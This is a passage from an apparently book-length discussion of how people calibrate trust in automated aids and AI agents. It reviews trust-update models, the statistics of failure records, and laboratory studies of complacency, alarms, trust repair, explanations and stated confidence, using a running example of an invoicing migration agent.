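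The model also predicted individual ratings fairly well. For each person, it used the data from the other 38 people, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang had modified the earlier models to use only the drones' record of success and failure, so the comparison may understate their accuracy.

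Some participants did not fit this pattern. Those whom Guo and Yang call oscillators had trust that rose and fell throughout. Those they call disbelievers had consistently low trust, and four people reported almost none in nearly every trial. The beliefs these people brought with them do not seem to have faded with experience, at least not within an hour.

If a machine's success rate stays constant, the model predicts that trust will settle at a fixed level. Writing r for the success rate, s for the success weight and f for the failure weight, the level is:

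trust = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a machine that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 0.75. The user will trust it too little even after thousands of tasks, and even if they know every result. Trust settles at the true success rate only if the weights are equal. A larger failure weight can make sense where a failure does more harm than a success does good, but the user's trust is then no longer an estimate of how often the machine works.

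The model also ignores the order of failures and how predictable they are, both of which seem to matter. Because a and b are running totals, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. Yet Lee and See report that a machine that starts badly and then improves is trusted less than its later performance deserves, perhaps because people have stopped using it. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects can reduce trust more than a large constant one, which operators can learn to work around. For example, a user can plan for an agent that always writes dates in the American order, even if it is a nuisance. Laboratory studies of how trust changes over time and how to repair it have tested several of these effects directly.

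### Why experience teaches slowly

Even a user who weighs every result perfectly needs a surprisingly long record to know much about an agent. Suppose it has completed n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, by the usual 95 percent standard, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

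(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Thirty clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 percent. It takes 300 clean runs to rule out rates above 1 percent, and 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1 percent. A user who gives the agent five jobs a week will need more than a year to reach 300.

Trust can easily exceed what this evidence supports. After 30 successes, the user in the example has a trust of 31/32, or 0.97, which amounts to expecting the agent to fail about 3 percent of the time. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who started with an open mind. But the record is almost as compatible with a failure rate of 5 or 6 percent, and a user who remembers only the estimate will not know how uncertain it is.

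Good resolution is even harder to learn. A company would need to run nearly 600 tasks with each of two agents to tell, by ordinary statistical standards, that one succeeds 95 percent of the time and the other 98 percent, even though the first makes two and a half times as many errors. If someone prefers one of these agents after using each for a month, the preference mostly reflects luck or how the agents write.

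The calculation also assumes that each task is an independent test. Thirty migrations from the same old system are closer to one test repeated 30 times. If every invoice in that system had a currency, the clean record doesn't show how the agent handles an invoice without one.

### Failures the user does not notice

A user with ten minutes for a report will miss some of an agent's failures, and will probably count those tasks as successes. If the agent fails in 10 percent of its tasks and the user notices a fifth of the failures, the user sees failures in only 2 percent of tasks.

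After 30 tasks, the agent will have failed about three times. The probability that it has never failed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. But the probability that the user has not noticed a failure is 0.98³⁰, so about 55 percent of such users would believe they had a perfect agent.

The 3/n rule also becomes much weaker, because it now puts an upper limit only on the rate of noticed failures. Thirty apparently clean runs rule out a noticed failure rate above roughly 10 percent. If the user notices one failure in five, the true failure rate could still be nearly 50 percent. The user also doesn't know what share of failures they notice, because they can't count the ones they missed.

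Missed failures raise trust, while weighting failures heavily lowers it. With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in this agent would settle at 0.94, slightly above its true success rate of 0.90. The two distortions would cancel out if the user noticed about 36 percent of the failures. A user's trust can therefore match an agent's reliability by accident, and it will stop matching when the number of failures the user notices changes.

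A better report might lower the user's trust. If it helped the user notice four failures in five, the failure rate the user experienced would rise from 2 to 8 percent and trust would fall from 0.94 to 0.79, although the agent had not changed. A company that judged reports by how much users trusted the agent would therefore choose the report that hid more failures. A trust of 0.79 is too low, but a user who has noticed the failures can correct it by counting them, which isn't possible for failures the user never saw.

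Users notice a smaller share of failures as their trust grows, because they check less. Lee saw this in the simulated plant, where operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, argues that visible imperfection can help people calibrate their trust. In one experiment, 104 people chased a moving target with two AI teammates and did not notice a slight reduction in the teammates' reliability. In another, with 119 people, lower reliability did improve calibration, because participants could recognize several errors. Rodriguez warns that this does not prove less reliable systems are better in general. Making an agent worse to teach its users would harm its work, and most agents already make enough errors for users to learn from if somebody points them out.

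### When the agent varies and changes

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, that each result is either a success or a failure, and that the person learns the result at once. The last two assumptions don't hold for the invoicing job. The agent converted most of the records correctly but got one field wrong in some, and the first sign of trouble came weeks later from a customer in Germany. It is not obvious whether the user should count the job as a failure, or how large a failure.

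The assumption that a machine's ability is constant is just as doubtful. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Over that period, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and it lagged behind accuracy on both. The study used only one software setup for each benchmark, so agents in commercial products may behave differently.

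They treat reliability as several separate properties. One is consistency, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. They ran each task five times and found that agents often failed on tasks they were able to solve. Suppose two agents both succeed 80 percent of the time, but one always succeeds on four kinds of task and always fails on a fifth, while the other has an 80 percent chance on every task. A user with good functional specificity can learn to check only the fifth kind of task with the first agent, but the second agent's failures have no pattern to learn.

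Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with technical faults such as a failed tool call, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Two people who use the same agent for the same work may therefore get different success rates because they word their instructions differently.

An agent could help by stating how confident it is in each result. Rabanser and colleagues measured two qualities of such statements, calibration and discrimination, which resemble Lee and See's calibration and resolution. Calibration is whether an agent that states 80 percent confidence succeeds 80 percent of the time, and it improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent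 that succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and states 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its statements don't help the user decide what to check.

A single level of trust is therefore misleading. Suppose 90 percent of the invoicing agent's work is conversions, which it gets right 98 percent of the time, and 10 percent is filling gaps, which it gets right 60 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is about 94 percent. A user who expects that rate on everything will slightly underestimate the agent on conversions and greatly overestimate it on gaps.

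New versions add another difficulty, because old experience may no longer apply. Suppose the user in the example has seen 200 successes and no failures, and then an update makes the agent fail one task in five. In the model, the user's trust is still 0.94 after 20 more tasks with four failures, and it takes about 120 tasks to fall to the new success rate of 0.80. Lee and See describe an older kind of model in which a fault affects trust most at first and the effect then fades exponentially. Someone who learned that way would forget the 200 successes sooner and adjust faster.

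But forgetting leaves the user with less evidence. If a developer replaces the model every two months and the user gives the agent five jobs a week, the user sees about 40 jobs per version. Even if all 40 go well and the user checks every one thoroughly, they can rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent. To rule out lower rates, they need results from other people, such as colleagues' records or the developer's tests. Lee and See recommend showing people a system's past performance and how it depends on the situation. For an agent, that would mean separate figures for each kind of work and each version, because an overall average would again hide the blank currencies.

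## Laboratory experiments with automated monitors, alarms and controls

Experiments on trust in machines usually put people in charge of a simulated plant, aircraft or inspection task, with an automatic aid that sometimes fails. The experimenters decide when the aid will fail and know the right answer on every trial, so they can measure closely how people react to each failure. But participants often learn within seconds whether the aid was right, unlike the invoicing user, who never found out.

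### Trust measured after every trial

John Lee and Neville Moray set the pattern for this work in 1992, with the first experiment on their simulated pasteurization plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe its design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater. They completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault. Lee reports that the full effect of a fault took several trials to appear.

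In Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996), any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component. Users probably see an agent as a single component, so a misspelled customer name might make them doubt the currencies too. These results need some caution because a 2021 repeat of the study produced inconsistent patterns, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts.

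Lee and Moray's pump failed only twice, which left open whether failures still affect trust more than successes do when failures are common. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, asked them which of two pictures they had seen before. Each person picked an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and people rated their trust in it from 0 to 100 after every trial.

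Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. At these rates, an aid must be right about three times in four for trust in it to rise. After the last trial, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 points for the three levels of reliability. So after only about ten minutes of use, people's trust reflected how good their aid was, though they had learned the outcome of all 40 trials.

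Changes in trust also depended on how the advice affected people's final answers, not only on whether it was correct. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice, but by 3.7 when they kept their answer and were right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Trust rose by 1.9 points when correct advice led people to change a wrong answer, and by 1.2 when they had already been right. A user who catches the currency error before the bills go out may therefore lose less trust in the agent than one who hears about it from a customer, although the agent made the same mistake.

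### Early and late failures

Several experiments suggest that people are more likely to stop relying on an aid if it fails early. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but reliance dropped significantly only after early ones. In two experiments reported in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), an early error substantially and persistently reduced reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference.

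A larger experiment seems to show the reverse. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators as they each watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, a false alarm that was either severe or minor. It came on the first image, the last image or one chosen at random. Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. The pairwise differences were significant only in the military setting.

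The results conflict less than they seem to, because Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end. People who saw the mistake first had since watched the system get 13 images right, while people who saw it last had seen no further images. The experiment therefore could not detect an early drop in trust if trust had recovered by the end. Guo and Yang's model also implies that a failure lowers trust more when the person has little experience with the system.

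An agent's first few jobs may therefore decide whether a new user keeps using it. These jobs should preferably be easy for the user to check, so that early trust or distrust has some basis. The order of items within a report could also affect trust. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust without improving the system by arranging its outputs so that good ones come last. A report that ends with a long run of passed tests might have this effect, although their participants judged a series of images rather than reports.

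### Complacency and competing tasks

People can miss an automation failure even when all the evidence is on the screen. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

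For some participants, an automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four fifths for people whose routine kept changing.

This difference appeared only when people also had the other tasks to do. When they only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. They could evidently see the failures, but steering and fuel management drew their attention away, and they had little reason to look back at a routine that always behaved the same way. It is harder to say whether they monitored too little, since spending more time on the gauges would have hurt their performance on the other tasks.

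An agent's user nearly always has other work to do, which is often why they gave the job to an agent. A product team that tests a report on people with nothing else to do will probably overestimate how many errors users will catch in ordinary use. The benefit of varying reliability is less likely to carry over to agents. Their reliability already varies from task to task, as Rabanser and colleagues found, but participants in the flight simulation could see each missed malfunction on a gauge, while the invoicing user would have had to open the right file to see the error.

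*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) examined a task closer to judging an agent's work. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The experimenters recorded how much of the relevant data each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, and compared it with what a full check required. Participants generally checked too little. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not always enough. A company could show new users a few past jobs that its agent got wrong and point out where the evidence of each error was. Users would then learn something about the agent's weaknesses before a serious failure.

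### False alarms and misses

An automated monitor can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a problem. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether these two errors affect different parts of people's behavior. Alarm researchers call people's response to an alarm "compliance" and their response to its silence "reliance", a narrower sense of that word than usual. In theory, false alarms should make people slower to act on an alarm, and misses should make them check more when there is no alarm.

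Dixon and colleagues had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while judging whether the value on a gauge had left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the value left the range on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the others had an aid that alerted them when it detected a problem. The two imperfect aids each gave the right signal on 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

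| Group | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed problems | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Aid with false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Aid with misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

The detection score measures how well people distinguished real problems from normal readings, with zero meaning they did no better than guessing. People whose aid raised false alarms scored significantly lower than people with no aid. They agreed with 35 percent of the false alarms, even though they knew to expect them. People whose aid missed problems compensated by watching the gauge themselves. They reported 95 percent of the problems it missed, and they did not score significantly lower than people with no aid.

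False alarms also affected how people responded when the aid was silent. The aid with false alarms never missed a problem, so people could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was quiet. But even on trials with no alarm and no problem, they steered significantly worse than people with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. If users of agents react the same way, flagging too many harmless things will make them less attentive to an agent's warnings and also less willing to believe a report that lists no problems, even if such reports are always correct.

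The rate at which people dismiss alerts is a poor measure of carelessness. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts shown to clinicians as they prescribed drugs. The clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of 600 overrides and judged 53 percent appropriate.

The average combined types of alert that differed greatly. Clinicians overrode about 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about patients' kidney function, but 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12 percent of the kidney overrides. The allergy alerts mostly wasted clinicians' time, whereas about two thirds of all kidney alerts were good advice that clinicians dismissed. Similarly, a company whose employees approve 95 percent of an agent's permission prompts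 needs to examine a sample of the approvals before it blames the employees or the prompts.

Repetition seems to matter more than tiredness. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder a clinician received during a patient's visit, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, but not as the number of patients rose. Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. These are correlations from medical records, so other explanations are possible, but they fit the idea that people stop reading approval prompts because they have learned that most contain nothing new.

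In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that using a diagnostic aid tends to make performance worse than having no aid when the aid is less than about 70 percent reliable. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), people may continue to depend on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75 percent, even when they would do better to ignore it. With a very good aid, people do better than they would alone but worse than if they had followed it every time.

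The 70 percent figure should not be applied to agents. The aids in these experiments mostly gave a yes or no answer, so flipping a coin could be right half the time. No coin could migrate 214 files of invoicing software. Whether an unreliable agent saves time depends mainly on the verification cost. Suppose a job takes T hours by hand, a thorough check of the agent's work takes c hours, and the user has to redo the job by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability r, using it saves time on average when

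c + (1 − r)T < T, which simplifies to r > c/T.

If a job takes 40 hours by hand and an agent's version takes 4 hours to check, the agent is worth trying even if it succeeds only a fifth of the time. If checking takes 36 hours, the agent has to succeed more than nine times in ten to be worth trying. This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, which is much easier to arrange in an experiment, where somebody knows the right answer. In real work, whether an agent was wrong to fill in a blank currency field as dollars, for example, depends on each customer's contract.

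### Repairing trust after an error

Trust often recovers without any special effort, as it did for Kahr and colleagues' participants. *The More You Know* (2019) describes two experiments with automated driving in which a malfunction lowered trust only temporarily. In the second experiment, people who had a more transparent system showed no such drop. Explaining a system's limits beforehand may therefore work better than apologizing afterwards.

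Apologies have mixed results, and timing seems to be one reason. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested this with 319 people in a virtual office building for *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015). A robot made a mistake while guiding people, who later had to decide whether to follow it out of the building in an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore people's willingness to follow it, but only if the robot offered it when they were making that decision, rather than immediately after the mistake.

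If this holds for agents, an apology in Monday's chat will have little effect on a decision the user makes on Friday. When it presents the next migration, the agent would do better to mention the earlier error and what has changed: "Last time I entered blank currencies as dollars. This time I left them blank and listed them below." The user can check that claim in a minute or two, so it is also better evidence than an apology.

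Attempts to repair trust also work less well after repeated errors. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a simulated robot that made three errors and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the end, none of these had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were the least effective. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment with a social robot in which explanations were largely ineffective when the error had serious consequences.

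An apology does not always help, even after a single error. The website OwnYourAI summarizes two studies in which a simple apology from an AI adviser did not restore people's confidence in its advice or their reliance on it. Most experiments on trust repair last only one session, so they cannot show whether a successful apology still has any effect a week later.

A more serious problem is that successfully repairing trust can make it less accurate. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked students to find a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, the students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes increased their trust and reliance, even when the detector did not deserve them. In Rodriguez's two studies of recommendation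 systems, with 526 and 529 people, explanations and extra controls could also lead to too much trust.

An agent that explains its currency error fluently could win back the user's trust and still be just as likely to repeat the error. Developers should therefore judge an explanation by whether it leads users to check the right things. For the invoicing agent, those would be other fields it might have guessed, such as tax rates or payment terms.

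### What the combined results show

Peter Hancock and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, collected 29 studies to find out what makes people trust robots. Only 10 met the criteria for pooling correlations, and 11 for pooling experimental results. The robot's characteristics, especially its performance, mattered most. The surroundings had a moderate effect, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics made a difference. In the experimental studies, the factors researchers manipulated changed trust by 0.71 standard deviations on average, which is a fairly large effect.

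In later work, differences between people matter somewhat more. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people's general tendency to trust automation helped predict their trust after the fortieth trial, even after accounting for the aid's reliability. That tendency had no significant effect on how much they adjusted their trust after each result. The machine's performance remains the strongest influence on trust in these experiments, but participants could usually see how well it had performed. An agent's user often sees only the agent's account of its performance, so the wording of that account may matter more than these results suggest.

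In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to examine what happens as machines take over more of a task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry the action out. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of these things or did them with less human involvement.

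They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how each outcome changed with the degree of automation. Performance improved with more automation as long as the system worked (0.51). When it failed and people had to take over, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34). More automation also went with less situation awareness (−0.29) and lower reported workload (−0.24), though the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

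The evidence for the costs is weaker than the evidence for the benefits. The result for situation awareness was only just significant, and some of the experiments found no cost. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Experienced operators in realistic conditions may cope better than students do with an unfamiliar simulation. Many users of agents are like the students, at least when they use an agent for work they could not do themselves.

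Onnasch and colleagues found that the drawbacks of automation were most likely to appear when it went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Agents go well past that point, since they choose and carry out hundreds of actions. But an agent can act on its own in some parts of a job and only analyze information in others. The invoicing agent could convert the dates and move the files by itself. For the blank currencies, it could list the affected customers, show which currency each contract uses, and leave the choice to the user.

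## Experiments on explanations, confidence and enforced reflection in AI advice

An agent that leaves the choice of currency to the user will probably still recommend one and give a reason. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which a person sees a recommendation from an AI system and decides whether to follow it. Many add something to the recommendation, such as an explanation or a confidence figure, or make the person stop and think before accepting it.

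### Explanations and acceptance

Many researchers expected explanations to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, because a bad recommendation should come with a bad reason. By 2020, several studies had found that people did better with explained advice than on their own. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people they advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51 percent accurate on their own and 75 percent accurate with the system's help, but the system alone was 87 percent accurate, so they would have done better by always following it.

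Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions like those on law school admission tests. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

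On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference.

This average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they tended to help when the answer was right and do harm when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

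Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI had low confidence. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their final accuracy did not improve. They may have doubted the AI's answer without being able to find the correct one.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that explanations had so often failed to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will just accept the AI's answer. They therefore expect an explanation to reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

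They tested this by asking participants to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The highlighted path led people to accept wrong answers less often in mazes 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Solving the largest mazes is hard work, while following a highlighted path is fairly easy.

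The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze step by step. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong answers. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

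Overreliance also fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents. In Kahneman's experiment, larger stakes barely changed how hard people worked at a task. The two results are compatible if money has more effect on whether people decide to check than on how hard they work once they start.

A simple calculation shows when it is worth checking an agent's work. Suppose a job contains an error with probability q, and a check that would find it takes c hours. The error takes F hours to fix if the user finds it now and L hours if it comes to light later. Accepting the work unchecked costs qL hours on average, and checking it costs c + qF. Checking therefore saves time when

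c < q(L − F)

If one job in ten contains an error, and the error takes 2 hours to fix now or 20 hours later, a check is worth making if it takes less than 1.8 hours. Opening three flagged invoices falls well within that limit, but a search that takes most of a day exceeds it. If the agent improves until only one job in a hundred contains an error, the limit falls to about 11 minutes. So as agents become more reliable, their work has to become quicker to check, or users will have good reason to stop checking it. Users may stop even sooner if somebody else, such as a colleague in accounts, has to fix the errors.

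Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that when people make decisions with AI advice, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare the highlighted path in a maze to a certificate in computer science, which makes it quick to check the solution to a problem that is very slow to solve.

Highlighting words in a film review does not let a person check the AI's answer without reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with. The AI may call a review positive and highlight some genuine praise, although the review ends by calling the film terrible.

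Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of these, people and AI together did not beat the better of the two alone, and in the other three they did just as well without the explanation. In the five results where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together always did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

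Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer also depends on the question. A path through a maze can show that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest one. Similarly, a single contract in euros is enough to show that the agent was wrong to assume every customer's contract is in dollars, but three contracts in dollars do not show that the assumption holds for the other customers.

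Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. For example, a user can read the currency on a contract whether or not the agent opened it. This is reassuring, given the evidence that reasoning traces do not always reflect what drove an agent's actions.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and their explanations are fluent even when the answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

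| What people saw | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Sources helped in both cases. With these figures, an explanation alone gives higher overall accuracy than sources alone only if the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time. Providing both gives higher accuracy than sources alone if the AI is right more than about 57 percent of the time.

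These thresholds apply only to this experiment, for which Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. But they show how a test of overall accuracy can mislead a developer. If the AI is usually right, adding an explanation can raise people's average accuracy while making them less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but did not click. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

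People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 percent of the time) than when it was consistent (83 percent). Only three of the explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those questions could have caused the difference. If the contradictions did cause it, an agent that edits inconsistencies out of its report may remove one of the few signs of trouble that users notice.

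Later experiments also suggest that people are poor at judging AI advice by its content. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, saw an AI's answers and then saw its explanations. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, but the participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing its answers and 48.8 percent after seeing its explanations. Their confidence rose even though their accuracy did not. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.

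*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment on self-diagnosis with an AI symptom checker. People became more confident when the AI confirmed their own diagnosis and often changed their minds when it contradicted them, whether or not it was right. It made no difference whether the AI's voice sounded human or mechanical. Most participants were under 35, so the effect may be larger or smaller in older people. Similarly, a user who already assumes that the old invoices were in dollars may be reassured when the agent assumes the same, and not check.

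### Stated confidence and the length of answers

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an early study of numerical confidence, found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions. According to Bansal and colleagues, people in that study predicted income categories with 65 percent accuracy alone and 73 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 75 percent.

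The experiments by Bansal and colleagues look more encouraging, because people who saw the AI's confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone. But everyone who saw a recommendation also saw a confidence figure, so we can't tell how much the figure contributed.

People may also not know how to interpret a percentage. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with medical questions, several participants complained that they did not understand how the AI's certainty was calculated. Many participants checked the answers even when they saw no uncertainty figures, because they already knew that AI systems make mistakes. The interface's prominent links and search tool may also have encouraged them to check.

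The phrase that introduces an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4 percent of answers after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent after "I am certain it's". Even phrases with nearly the same meaning could have different effects, with reliance at 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent after "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so chance may explain some of this gap. Even so, an agent should probably use the same phrase each time for the same level of confidence.

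*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how a language model's expressions of uncertainty affect people answering medical questions. Participants who saw the model express uncertainty relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves, particularly when the model used the first person.

Expressing doubt is most useful when an answer is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can identify such answers from a model's explanations. In their experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

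The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored between 75 and 78 percent, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 60 percent. The explanations evidently failed to convey much of what the models' internal confidence indicated about which answers were likely to be wrong.

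Steyvers and colleagues then varied how long the explanations were and how much confidence they expressed. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with a bare, roughly nine-word statement of confidence, which is not a meaningful difference. If reports work the same way, a longer account of the migration will make the user more confident in it without making the currency error easier to find.

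In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, people's estimates were more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The simulation kept only the judgments people had made when the two happened to agree. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects. On questions where they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

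A warning is therefore most useful to someone who can find a better answer. The people in this experiment had no other source to consult, whereas the invoicing user can ask a colleague which customers pay in euros. The agent also needs a reasonable idea of where it is likely to be wrong. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested are now old, but Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents are not consistently better at judging this.

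### Making people think first

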